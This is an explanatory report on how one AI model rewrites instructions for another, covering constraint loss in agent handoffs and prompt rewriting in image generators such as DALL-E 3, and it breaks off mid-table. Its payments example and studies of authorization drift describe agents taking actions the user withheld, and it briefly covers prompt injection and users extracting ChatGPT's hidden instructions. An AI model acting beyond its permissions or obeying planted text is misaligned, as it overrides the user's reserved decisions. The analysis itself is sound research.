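# When One AI Model Rewrites Instructions for Another

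## What does it mean for one model to rewrite instructions for another?

Many AI products pass a person's request through more than one model. One language model, the *rewriter*, receives the request and writes a new version of it. Another model, the *downstream model*, or ordinary software such as a search engine or a payment system, then acts on the new version, often without access to the original. The *handoff* is both the message that passes between them and the act of passing it. A chain can contain several handoffs, each of which counts as one *hop*.

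Such chains are one kind of compound AI system, a term that Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) used in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* for systems that handle a task with several interacting parts, which may include repeated calls to models, search components or outside tools. In early 2024 their colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60 per cent of language-model applications used some form of retrieval and 30 per cent used chains of several steps. Some compound systems don't need to rewrite anything. AlphaCode 2, one of the paper's examples, generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem and filtered them, which does not depend on rewording the problem. This report is about the narrower group of pipelines in which one model's text becomes the next component's instructions.

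### Where the rewriting happens

Image generators are probably the most familiar case. When a developer requests a picture through OpenAI's image tool, a general language model revises the prompt before the image model receives it. The developer can read the revision in the revised_prompt field. In OpenAI's example, the request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds a "warm, heartwarming style". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* documents the same step for image models that Microsoft hosts, and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, also has its language model write the image prompt.

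In agent systems the rewriter is usually an *orchestrator*, an agent that splits a task and writes instructions for other agents, called *subagents*, which each work in a separate context. According to the documentation for Anthropic's agent toolkit, a subagent normally sees none of the orchestrator's conversation and receives only a single string of text from it. (The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.) If the string leaves out a file path or an earlier decision, the subagent has to work without it. The orchestrator may also rewrite the subagent's report by summarising it for the user. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing an open-source agent framework, notes that the interface between orchestrator and subagent "is fundamentally a prompt". Whether the task is specified correctly therefore depends on how well the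 orchestrator writes, because there is no typed contract for software to check.

A *tool call* is a structured command, with a tool's name and arguments, that a model issues to software. Turning a sentence into a tool call is a severe form of rewriting because the call can't include anything that lacks a matching argument. A payment tool might accept a vendor, an amount and a date, but it probably has no field for "but ask me first". Search queries have a looser format, but models rewrite requests to fit them too. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher's question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a target named CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". The query can also include details that weren't in the request. If a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become "good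 vegan restaurants San Francisco".

Agents also pass one another summaries that nobody intended as instructions but that the next agent still works from. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tests four routes for passing on information. In three of them, an intermediate agent writes a summary, forwards the transcript to a separate summariser, or drafts a report for some audience. In the fourth, the system stores the exchange word for word in shared memory and retrieves it later, so nothing is rewritten at that point. A single long-running agent has a similar problem when it compresses its own history to save space. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the compressed version drops a constraint from early in the session, nothing signals the error, later reasoning builds on it, and no one can repair it once the original history is gone.

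### Why designers accept it

One model often rewrites instructions for another because people type short or vague requests, and because search engines generally handle a few keywords better than a conversational question. Another common reason is that a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic argues that subagents help with this because one can explore dozens of files and return a short summary, which keeps the files out of the main conversation.

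*The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) adds specialisation and cost as reasons to split work among agents, arguing that groups of smaller agents often outperform expensive general-purpose deployments. Splitting the work also allows safety rules to be added when tasks are assigned. In the paper's architecture, a planning unit breaks the goal into subtasks and a policy unit sets constraints on how agents may perform them. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer give a document-reviewing subagent tools for reading but not editing. Although delegation can lose a user's constraint, it can also add one the user never thought of.

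The vendors do not always recommend rewriting. xAI advises developers to bypass the language model and call the image service directly if they already have the exact prompt they want.

### A notation and an example

A request *u* = (*g*, *B*) consists of a goal *g* and a set of *constraints* *B*, which limit how anyone may pursue the goal. This split comes from *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 600 office tasks that agents delegate to one another. In *MasDrift*, *B* has three components: the actions that the user has reserved, the sensitive items together with the audiences allowed to see them, and a critical constraint in ordinary language.

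The rewriter produces a handoff

*h* = T(*u*, *c*),

where *c* is the rewriter's own context, such as saved memories, a system prompt, a deadline or a plan already under way. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, use nearly the same form. The downstream model then acts on *h* alone.

If *h* lacks something that was in *B*, even a more capable downstream model can at best guess that it is missing. Anything *h* adds to *u* came from *c* or was invented by the rewriter. Each further hop repeats the formula, so *h*₂ = T₂(*h*₁, *c*₂), and a constraint lost at the first hop returns only by luck or because *c*₂ happens to contain it.

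"On *h* alone" is a simplification. Subagents have system prompts, and the executing models in Sun and colleagues' experiments also had the task's goal and a list of possible actions. But those models did not have the full policy record to check the handoff against, which is the part of the assumption that matters.

Suppose someone in an accounts department types, "Prepare Friday's vendor payments, none above 5,000 dollars, and send nothing until I approve." The goal is a prepared batch of payments, and the constraints (*B*) are the 5,000-dollar ceiling and the approval rule. The orchestrator then tells a payments subagent, "Process Friday's vendor payments under 5,000 dollars."

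The new version drops the approval rule, though it reads like a competent abbreviation. It also changes "prepare" to "process", which in a payments office could easily include sending. A subagent that follows the new sentence conscientiously may well pay the vendors. The ceiling has moved slightly too, because the new version excludes a payment of exactly 5,000 dollars, which the original allowed.

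One task in *MasDrift* is similar. The agents must validate pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but they may not issue any payments until the user approves, even though the tool for issuing them is available alongside the tools for reading and drafting. Xu and colleagues include no attacker, so the pressure to overstep comes from the agents' ordinary tendency to finish a workflow.

### Five kinds of change

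The simplest change is *omission*. The instruction "Prepare Friday's vendor payments, none above 5,000 dollars" leaves out the approval rule and changes nothing else. The rest is accurate, so checking the handoff for false statements would not reveal the omission.

*Weakening* keeps the subject of a constraint but turns the rule into advice, as in "Prepare Friday's vendor payments, none above 5,000 dollars; the user would like to look them over if time allows." In Sun and colleagues' illustration, a reviewer establishes that nobody may share a vendor summary outside the company without security approval, which is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not block the deadline, and the next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but requests the send anyway. They distinguish *semantic availability*, where the information is still present,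 from *operational preservation*, where it still restricts what the next agent may do. They also break a binding condition into four parts, which for the payments would be the stop ("do not send"), the prerequisite that would lift it (approval), the person with authority to grant that (the user), and what the agent may do in the meantime (leave the batch in draft). The weakened version above still mentions the user and hints at the approval, but it omits the stop.

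*Addition* puts in something the user did not ask for, such as "start with the vendors who offer early-payment discounts". This is the hardest kind to judge, because the rewrite is often meant to supply missing detail from *c*, as with the vegan restaurants. A fair test may be whether the detail can be traced to something the user supplied. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems in which an orchestrator delegates to other models, reports that models put unsupported information into the queries they delegate, though this also happens outside delegation. Additions can also undo a constraint. Adding "The user has approved this batch" switches off the approval rule, and Xu and colleagues classify a constraint as weakened when it is treated as already satisfied.

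*Substitution* replaces one element of an instruction with another. "Prepare" might become "process", or a ceiling of 5,000 dollars might become 50,000. The position paper *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from coding agents: "do not delete outside auth" (a folder of login code) turns into "clean up irrelevant files", and permission to inspect a system becomes permission to edit its live configuration.

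The remaining kind keeps the right value but attaches it to the wrong item, as in the rewrite "Prepare Friday's vendor payments, and send nothing above 5,000 dollars until I approve." Nearly every word comes from the original, so a comparison by shared vocabulary would rate it highly. But the figure now limits the approval rule instead of the payments, so large payments may enter the batch and small ones may go out unapproved. In tool calls, the corresponding error is a correct command aimed at the wrong person or record. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request to email Alex that reaches a different Alex. Across 60 tasks, five models and six methods of using tools, the models never selected the wrong tool, but with the baseline methods that favoured acting, they still acted on the wrong entity in 24 to 26 per cent of runs. This was a controlled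 diagnostic test, so the figures don't estimate how often the error happens in everyday use.

Real handoffs mix these changes. The orchestrator's one-line version of the payments request contains an omission and two substitutions. *Constraint loss* occurs when any of these changes weakens or removes a constraint before it reaches the model that should follow it. *Intent drift* is the broader term for a growing difference between what the user asked for and what the handoffs contain.

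### Three causes of the same bad result

If the vendors are paid on Friday without the user's approval, the payment is an *unauthorised action*, one that the user had withheld permission for or reserved for later approval. The bank statement will not show what led to the payment.

The rewriter may have lost the constraint without an attacker, because it had to keep the summary short or because a plan was already under way. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "loss" and distinguishes it from tampering, where someone changes the requirement on purpose. An attacker can alter *h* after the rewriter has written it, or plant text in *c* so that the rewriter itself produces a bad *h*. Planted text that a model treats as an instruction is a *prompt injection*. It can also reach the downstream model directly, leaving the handoff unchanged.

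Tampering and accidental loss can change instructions in the same way. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a simulated attacker weakened a requirement to advice, relaxed a threshold, dropped an exception or deleted the requirement altogether. A summariser could make any of these changes by accident. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Stating constraints explicitly helps against accidental loss but can fail against a well-formed forgery. A cryptographic signature exposes changes made in transit, but it doesn't help if the list of constraints was already incomplete when the system signed it.

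The handoff may also have kept both the ceiling and the approval rule intact, and the downstream model sent the payments anyway. Models can disregard parts of instructions that they received in full. *Beyond Facts* (2025) describes models that acknowledge that a response may not fully satisfy the query and then give the incorrect answer anyway. When a model uses tools, it can breach its instructions gradually. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) defines its subject as overreach that accumulates through steps that each look reasonable, and lists scheduling unauthorised follow-up operations as one form. A payments agent might draft the batch, verify the bank details, and then queue the payments for five o'clock as the last stage of "preparing" the batch.

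To tell a damaged handoff from a disobeyed one, we need to compare *h* with *u* and the action with *h*. Sun and colleagues designed their experiments to make this distinction. They confirmed that a reviewer model had correctly identified the constraint, held the underlying permissions fixed, and varied only the handoff. When the handoff included the constraint unaltered, the executing models took no forbidden actions, so in those tasks the damage came from the rewriting. However, the tasks were synthetic and the executing models were instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative, so the result does not show that downstream models generally obey a faithful handoff.

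Comparing *h* with *u* also catches cases where the constraint is lost but nothing bad happens, which can't be detected from the outcome alone. Xu and colleagues call this a near miss. A cautious subagent that receives "Process Friday's vendor payments under 5,000 dollars" might still check with the user before sending anything. The user would have no complaint about that Friday, but a different subagent could receive the same sentence the following week and pay the vendors without checking.

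## Why do image generators rewrite prompts, and how do they do it?

Image models learn from pictures paired with captions, which tend to be longer and more descriptive than what people type. Someone may ask for "a portrait of a veterinarian", while the caption of a similar training picture might describe the coat, the examination room and the lighting. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this gap is the likely reason image models do badly with short prompts and do better when a language model expands them first. Developers sometimes widen the gap themselves. For DALL-E 3, introduced in 2023, OpenAI trained a captioning model to write better descriptions of the training pictures. This presumably helped the image model follow detailed text, but it also made ordinary requests even less like the text it had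 learned from.

Longer prompts alone don't seem to be enough, though. Chen and colleagues had Llama 3, an open language model, expand prompts without any special training. They tested the results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture has the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. The image model FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 0.70 to 0.74. Most of the gain came from placing objects correctly (0.22 to 0.54), while the score for giving each object its own colour fell from 0.49 to 0.41. In a separate comparison on prompts from real users, expansion without special training made pictures from another generator, JanusPro, match the requests less well.

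A language model can also interpret parts of a prompt that an image model interprets poorly. *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, gives the example "The large ball broke the table because it was made of metal", in which "it" means the ball. Another example is a scene set in the capital of China with the country's national flower. A rewriter can name Beijing and peonies outright, so the image model doesn't have to infer them.

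### DALL-E 3 step by step

When people used DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, their requests went to GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, which wrote the prompts for DALL-E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company had tuned GPT-4 to turn a vague request into a more detailed prompt by "filling in interesting details".

In *Now add a walrus* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison examined the messages that passed between the two models. He asked for a posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco Formula 1 race. GPT-4 turned this into four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image, and three of them included yachts that Willison had not mentioned. In the browser's network traffic, a later request from the same conversation appears as an ordinary tool call containing the finished prompt, an image size and a "seed", a number that helps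 to reproduce an earlier picture. Users could read the prompts by clicking on the images, although a system message told ChatGPT not to list them in its replies.

The mix of styles came from instructions that OpenAI gave GPT-4 and that users later extracted. OpenAI did not publish them, but Willison reproduced the extraction and argues that a model is very unlikely to invent leaks like this. The extracted instructions also agree with the system card on several points. Unless the user asked for a particular number of images, GPT-4 was to write four captions, as different from one another as possible. Each had to begin with the type of image, and at least one or two of the four had to describe photos.

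Other rules changed what the user had asked for. If a request named an artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, GPT-4 had to replace the name with three adjectives for the style, plus a related movement or era and the artist's main medium. It could therefore keep Van Gogh's name but not Picasso's. The instructions ruled out pictures of politicians and other public figures. GPT-4 also had to change "president" to "politician" and "silently" replace references to real people with generic descriptions that kept only gender and physique, even if the user had asked it to leave the prompt alone.

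For pictures with people in them, GPT-4 had to state each person's descent and gender without changing the number of people. This rule was a response to an early trial in which the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. Leaving such details out of a prompt can also let other words influence them. In OpenAI's example, a woman plays the violin next to a man with a guitar. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, and when it called the guitarist African, she did not. The picture will show these details whether or not the prompt states them, but when a rewriter adds them, people can read its choices in the prompt.

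OpenAI also tried adding a second rewriter after the first. OpenAI scored the resulting prompts against its own idea of good behaviour, and the scores are only useful for comparing set-ups. GPT-4 with tuned instructions scored 64.0. Passing its prompts through GPT-4 again raised the score to 75.3, and using a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the job instead raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone because a second pass would have made the system slower and more complicated.

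According to the system card, rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases or go against what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none and gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

When developers used DALL-E 3 through an API, the interface that lets one program call another, they received the picture along with the rewritten prompt, which was in a field called revised_prompt. In an example Microsoft published, a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline became an 86-word prompt. The revision puts the sun low in the sky, makes the Space Needle prominent, and adds parks, the water of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier in the distance. It doesn't contradict the request, and the sample picture is richer than the one made from the original prompt. But a customer who wanted a grey morning would have to notice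 the sunset and ask again.

### Rewriting for quality and rewriting for safety

The yachts and the sunset are there to make a better picture, while the rules on artists and public figures are meant to prevent output the system's owner doesn't want. OpenAI's rewriter also described branded objects in generic terms. Microsoft says its default rewriting was supposed to discourage copyrighted characters, public figures, and sexual, hateful or violent content, among other things.

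Quality and safety rewrites need different tests, because a quality rewrite should bring the picture closer to the request, while a safety rewrite often has to move it further away. If someone asks for a famous singer on a stage and gets an unknown singer instead, the picture could reasonably score lower on a benchmark like GenEval but would pass a safety test. The revised_prompt field doesn't help much in separating the two kinds of change, because it combines them in a single text.

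The rule about descent and gender is harder to classify. Like a quality rewrite, it fills in something the user left open, but it follows a policy about how DALL-E 3's pictures should look as a whole rather than a guess about what this user wants.

A developer could refuse a request instead of rewriting it, so the user would at least know that a rule had applied. Silently rewriting the prompt gives the user a usable picture but hides why it differs from the request. OpenAI used both methods, partly because rewriting did not catch everything. The early version of DALL-E 3 occasionally drew public figures even when the prompt contained no name to remove. OpenAI therefore added more refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier that checks finished pictures.

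When a classifier detected a sexualised picture that came from an innocent prompt, OpenAI's system left the wording unchanged and sent the prompt again with a flag that steered the image model away from that kind of result. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7 per cent in the launch version.

### How researchers train a rewriter

GPT-4 was a general model following written rules, but researchers have also trained language models specifically to rewrite image prompts, usually in two stages. First, the rewriter learns to imitate good examples. Then it writes several versions of a prompt, an image model draws each one, and training makes the versions whose pictures earn higher rewards more likely in future. In the notation of the previous section, the rewriter turns the request *u* into *h*, the image model G produces the picture G(*h*), and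 the reward has the form *r*(*u*, G(*h*)). The reward compares only the picture with the request, so nothing compares *h* with *u* directly.

*PromptEnhancer* follows this plan closely. Wang and colleagues started with 3.26 million pictures and had a captioning model write short descriptions to stand in for user prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded these into detailed prompts and explained its reasoning. The researchers then used Gemini to remove expansions that changed the meaning or lost information. Finally, annotators looked at pictures made from the remaining candidates and chose the best. This left 485,119 examples for the first stage.

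The second stage used a reward model built to judge pictures on 24 points, such as counting, negation and whether text appears in the right place. For each of about 50,000 further prompts, the rewriter produced eight versions, and training favoured the versions whose pictures scored best.

The trained rewriter raised the accuracy of Tencent's HunyuanImage 2.1 by an average of 5.1 percentage points across the 24 categories tested. Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for counting and 17.2 for impossible scenes. It fell slightly in two categories, text layout (0.7 points) and interactions without physical contact, such as one person looking at another (0.9). The researchers created the benchmark themselves, and its English prompts are typically around 500 characters long, so it measures help with long, complicated requests more than with the short ones usually cited as the reason for rewriting. The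 training prompts weren't written by users either.

Chen and colleagues skip the imitation stage, because in their early experiments it made the rewriter overfit to its training prompts. They train by preference alone. For each request, the rewriter writes several candidates, and FLUX or another image model draws them. A model that can read both text and pictures then compares the pictures in pairs on several criteria. The preferred picture gets one point, the other loses one, and a tie changes nothing. The candidate with the highest total becomes the chosen rewrite *h*₊ and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected rewrite *h*₋. Training minimises the average of

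−log σ( β log [π(*h*₊|*u*) / π₀(*h*₊|*u*)] − β log [π(*h*₋|*u*) / π₀(*h*₋|*u*)] ).

Here π(*h*|*u*) is the probability that the rewriter produces *h* when given *u*, and π₀ is the same probability at the start of the training round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison with π₀ counts. The loss falls when the rewriter becomes more likely than before to write the chosen version and less likely to write the rejected one. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

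The resulting rewriter raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the untrained expansion. The image model also gave objects the right colours more often than with the original prompts (0.56 against 0.49), so training reversed the decline that untrained expansion had caused. Larger rewriters generally did better. A rewriter trained with one image model also worked well with others, which Chen and colleagues attribute to image models having learned from similar captions. If they are right, this lends some further support to the explanation based on captions.

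### When the reward favours things nobody asked for

Chen and colleagues trained two versions of their rewriter. They rewarded the general version for image quality and for matching the request, and the aesthetics version for beauty as well. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged how often the resulting pictures matched real users' requests better than DALL-E 3's pictures did.

| Image model | Original prompt | General rewriter | Aesthetics rewriter |
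|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.419 | 0.561 | 0.424 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.360 | 0.575 | 0.391 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.425 | 0.542 | 0.401 |
| JanusPro | 0.392 | 0.421 | 0.317 |

Rewarding the rewriter for beauty eliminated nearly all of the gain in accuracy. With Stable Diffusion and JanusPro, images matched requests less well with the aesthetics rewriter than with no rewriting. The aesthetics rewriter did make images more beautiful, as it was trained to do. With FLUX.1-schnell, its win rate for beauty was 0.818, against 0.476 for the general rewriter. Chen and colleagues looked at examples and found that the aesthetics rewriter often added objects and ornament that drew attention away from the main subject.

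A reward for matching the request can also fail to penalize additions the user didn't ask for. Chen and colleagues' system judges the match by breaking the request into questions. For "four apples on a table", the questions might be whether there are four apples, whether there is a table, and whether the apples are on it. A picture that also had a vase, a candle and a sleeping cat would pass all three. *PromptEnhancer* has a check for negation, which can catch an unwanted item if the user ruled it out ("no scallions"), but people rarely list everything they don't want. The rewritten prompts in Chen and colleagues' experiment also grew steadily longer during training, and the longer ones tended to win. Some of the extra words probably made the request clearer, but the correlation with length doesn't show which words did that and which were decoration.

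Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, tried to deal with invented detail using FaithRewriter, a system that uses pictures to find errors in rewrites. A language model first expands the request, and an image model draws the result. A second model that can read pictures compares the drawing with the original request, identifies the words that caused any clear error and corrects them. It is instructed not to add unrelated details. The image model then draws the corrected version. Liu and colleagues keep the example only if the new picture fixes the error, preserves the request and has no new faults. They keep between 35 and 45 per cent of the original candidates.

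FaithRewriter uses pictures only in training. The finished rewriter takes only text as input, because generating and checking a picture for every request would take too long. It learns from pairs in which the flawed rewrite and the corrected one are both long and fluent, so it can't do well just by writing more. In one example, the request was for an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table". An ordinary rewrite led the image model to draw a coffee table, while FaithRewriter's version kept the size and left out the table.

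On Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, Gemini checked each picture against the request by answering questions about it. The original prompts scored 62.1, a rewriter trained on text alone scored 68.8 and FaithRewriter scored 74.8. In a separate comparison, asking a language model to criticise its own rewrites without a picture barely changed the score (66.4 to 66.5), which suggests that the pictures contributed something. FaithRewriter's gain was much smaller on GenEval, where the score rose from 0.87 to 0.89.

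Rewritten prompts sometimes scored below the originals in Liu and colleagues' tests, although they write that all the rewriting methods did better. All three judging models gave lower scores to pictures from prompts rewritten by a small Llama model not trained for rewriting than to pictures from the original prompts. On a separate rating of how well the picture fits the text, two of the three judges put every rewriter except FaithRewriter below the original prompt, including *PromptEnhancer*. When 62 participants ranked pictures by how faithfully they followed the request, however, those from the original prompts came last, with an average rank of 3.55 out of 4, and FaithRewriter's came first, with 1.41. The participants may have noticed errors that the judging models missed, or a polished picture may simply look more faithful than a plain one.

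### What image products do in late 2026

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on March 4, 2026, and existing deployments on its Azure cloud service no longer work. Azure customers could not turn off the prompt rewriting or change its rules.

Google's Imagen models gave developers more control. Google's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that the rewriter was on by default, but developers could disable it with one setting, at some risk to image quality. In Google's web console, users could also request an expanded prompt and edit it before generating an image. The API returned the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words, so developers could not see how the rewriter had changed longer prompts, which had more details to lose.

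That documentation may soon be as outdated as DALL-E 3's. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* announced that all Imagen models would shut down as early as August 17, 2026, and told developers to move to Gemini's image models.

OpenAI's current image models still work with rewritten prompts. In September 2026, OpenAI's guide covered two image models, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and Flare. When a developer calls them through the Responses API, which is meant for conversations and multi-step tasks, the request first goes to a general model such as GPT-6 Astra. That model revises the prompt and returns the revision, as in the cat-and-otter example. OpenAI's June documentation described the same step for the previous generation of image models. People using the developer's app see the revision only if the developer chooses to show it.

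OpenAI also offers a separate Image API, where the developer's request names the image model directly and includes no general model. This is the more obvious choice for someone who wants their exact words used, although the image service may still process the prompt.

It is harder to tell where the rewriting happens in Google's current models. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes image generation as a native ability of Gemini, and Google says the models reason about a prompt before generating an image. If one model does both, there may be no separate handoff to inspect. However, at least one version seems to have a handoff. Tool descriptions that Weiss (2026), in *Nano Banana "Base model mode"*, obtained unofficially from Nano Banana Pro instruct Gemini 3 Pro to write a detailed English caption for a separate image model.

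Google lets developers request a record of the model's "thoughts", which might reveal part of this process. But in *Unable to check thoughts*, a post on Google's developer forum from around December 2025, a user reported that the record was unavailable when they requested an image without accompanying text. Even when the record is available, it may not contain the exact words the image model received, which revised_prompt is meant to provide.

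## When does a rewritten image prompt stop matching the request?

Nearly every request for a picture leaves most details unspecified, so an addition like the Seattle sunset can be consistent with the request and still produce the wrong picture. Whether a rewrite matches depends partly on whether we compare it with the words someone typed or with the picture they wanted, and researchers usually have only the words.

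### An experiment with a known target

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving people a picture to copy. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person had 25 minutes to reproduce one of 15 target images by writing prompts, and had to submit at least ten. The targets came from business and marketing, graphic design, and architectural photography. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. After exclusions, they analysed 18,560 prompts from 1,893 people.

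The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first used DALL-E 2, an older model that takes prompts as written. The second used DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4. The third, which they called the "verbatim" group, also used DALL-E 3, but with a hidden instruction before every prompt telling GPT-4 to leave the wording alone. Participants did not know that a model might rewrite their prompts.

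To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and compared each one with the target using CLIP, a neural network trained on images and text together. CLIP converts an image into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*, and images with similar content or appearance get similar embeddings. For two embeddings **a** and **b**, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

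cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A prompt's score is the average for its ten images.

Participants whose prompts went to DALL-E 3 verbatim scored 0.0164 higher on average than the DALL-E 2 group, or about 0.19 standard deviations. With the usual rewriting, DALL-E 3's advantage was only 0.0069. Rewriting therefore removed 58 per cent of the gain from the better model (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 76 per cent). These effects are small compared with the differences between targets, as participants averaged 0.892 on the easiest target and 0.669 on the hardest.

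The evidence that DALL-E 3 with rewriting was any better than DALL-E 2 is weaker than the evidence that rewriting hurt. In the main analysis, the difference between the rewriting group and the DALL-E 2 group only just reached significance (*p* = 0.042). In several of the registered comparisons, the rewriting group's best attempts were better, but its first attempts and average scores were not significantly different. The verbatim group did better than the rewriting group on first, average and best attempts, and the results were the same with DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to agree more closely with human judgement.

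Jahani and colleagues also ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. This produced only about half of the verbatim group's gain. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model, partly by writing more. People in the rewriting group wrote prompts about as long as the verbatim group's, so they seem to have made a similar effort for a smaller gain. The researchers read the rewrites and found that GPT-4 had often added extraneous details or subtly changed the meaning.

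A copying task is unusually hard for a rewriter. GPT-4 could not see the target image, and any detail it added lowered the score unless the target happened to include it. The researchers separately showed the targets to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and asked it to write prompts. On the target that was easiest for both GPT-4V and the participants, GPT-4V's prompts averaged 0.944 and the participants' averaged 0.892. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the rewriter mainly lacked information about the target, since a similar model wrote good prompts after seeing the image.

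GPT-4 still changed 59 per cent of the prompts in the verbatim group. On a text-similarity scale where 100 is an exact match, the prompts that reached the image model averaged 77 against the originals in the verbatim group and 44 in the rewriting group. The experiment therefore compared light rewriting with heavy rewriting, and the loss relative to no rewriting may be greater than 58 per cent.

The models also date from 2023. Newer image models follow detailed prompts more closely, so both the user's details and the rewriter's additions could show up more clearly. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

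### Why benchmarks show gains instead

Like the trained rewriters in the previous section, newer ones raise benchmark scores. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) reports that its largest rewriter raised the image model Qwen-Image-2.1's overall score on Qwen-Image-Bench from 54.36 to 62.17. With GPT-5.5, a general language model, as the rewriter, the score reached 60.10, so most of the gain didn't require a specially trained rewriter.

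These results are compatible with the experiment because the two measure different things. A benchmark typically compares the picture G(*h*) with the request *u*, whereas Jahani and colleagues compared G(*h*) with a target picture *x*, which *u* described only in part. If *h* adds a detail that *u* left open, the benchmark score may stay the same, or even rise if the benchmark also rewards attractive pictures, but the similarity to *x* will probably fall. *Qwen-Image-PE* lists better lighting, composition and detail among its gains, but more expressive lighting would not have helped a participant copy a plainly lit photograph.

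The benchmark gains therefore apply mainly to people who would accept many different pictures, such as someone who wants an attractive poster for a village fair, and to people whose long prompts contain counts and positions that the image model would otherwise get wrong. The experiment's results apply to people who know what they want and are willing to keep trying, such as a designer matching an existing set of photographs. The same person may start with a vague idea and then want something specific once a promising picture appears.

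Requests for impossible scenes are a more difficult case. Tencent's trained rewriter greatly improved pictures of such scenes, but *Maestro* (2025), a paper about a system that repeatedly improves its own image prompts, reports that a language model may treat a fantastical prompt as illogical and "fix" it into something fundamentally different.

### Measuring whether a rewrite keeps the request

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, tested whether rewritten prompts preserved the original request by comparing the two texts. Their system, RATTPO, tries up to 160 rewrites of a prompt, scores the resulting pictures, and keeps the wording that scores highest. A separate language model then read each original prompt beside its final rewrite and looked for changes in style, objects, attributes, counts and relations. It found none in RATTPO's rewrites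 on either of two sets of 64 prompts. On one set, it found changes in five to ten of the 64 rewrites (7.8 to 15.6 per cent), depending on the element, by Promptist, an older rewriter trained mainly to make pictures more attractive. In one example, the request was for a raccoon with a cane and a garbage bag, and Promptist left out the bag.

Finding no drift in 64 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5 per cent, but the definition of drift matters more. The judge had instructions to ignore additions that were compatible with the request, and even an omitted count or relation if the rewrite did not contradict it. RATTPO turned "A car drives on a road" into a prompt for a classic cream-coloured car on a sunlit Mediterranean road, with olive trees, lavender fields and distant villages. This rewrite is faithful by the judge's rules, although someone who had imagined a grey car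 in the rain would probably disagree.

When Liu and colleagues collected training examples for FaithRewriter, they checked the images rather than the rewritten prompts. They found a clear failure in 55 to 65 per cent of the images made from ordinary rewrites. But they had deliberately looked for difficult prompts, and the image model may have caused some of the failures.

The most informative measurement is probably the one in Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, because it examines both the rewritten text and the resulting picture. The paper is about things that a prompt mentions without asking to see them. Its 698 prompts cover four situations:

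- The prompt rules something out, as in a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene".
- A character only thinks about something, such as a woman at a station imagining that a dead friend will arrive.
- The thing is part of a comparison, as in a vest "as green as a cucumber".
- Something hides the thing from view, such as a message on the side of a whiteboard that faces a man's chest.

The researchers count an error if the horse or the cucumber appears in the picture in a way the prompt didn't call for. Claude Opus 5 labeled most of the pictures, and its labels agreed substantially with those of human annotators. The researchers then gave five open image models the original prompts, rewrites from the official Qwen-Image rewriter, and rewrites from Magic Prompt, the rewriter of the image company Ideogram.

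In the first three situations, Ideogram's rewriter eliminated 58 per cent of the errors and Qwen's eliminated 21 per cent. But when a prompt ruled something out, Qwen's rewriter raised the error rate of its own image model from 64 to 81 per cent. It also raised the error rate for hidden things in all five image models, to between 84 and 91 per cent, while Ideogram's rewriter made little difference there. The table shows how often each rewriter treated the unwanted thing in each way, as a percentage of its rewrites.

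| Situation | Rewriter | Left it out | Said it was absent | Only mentioned it | Asked to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Qwen | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
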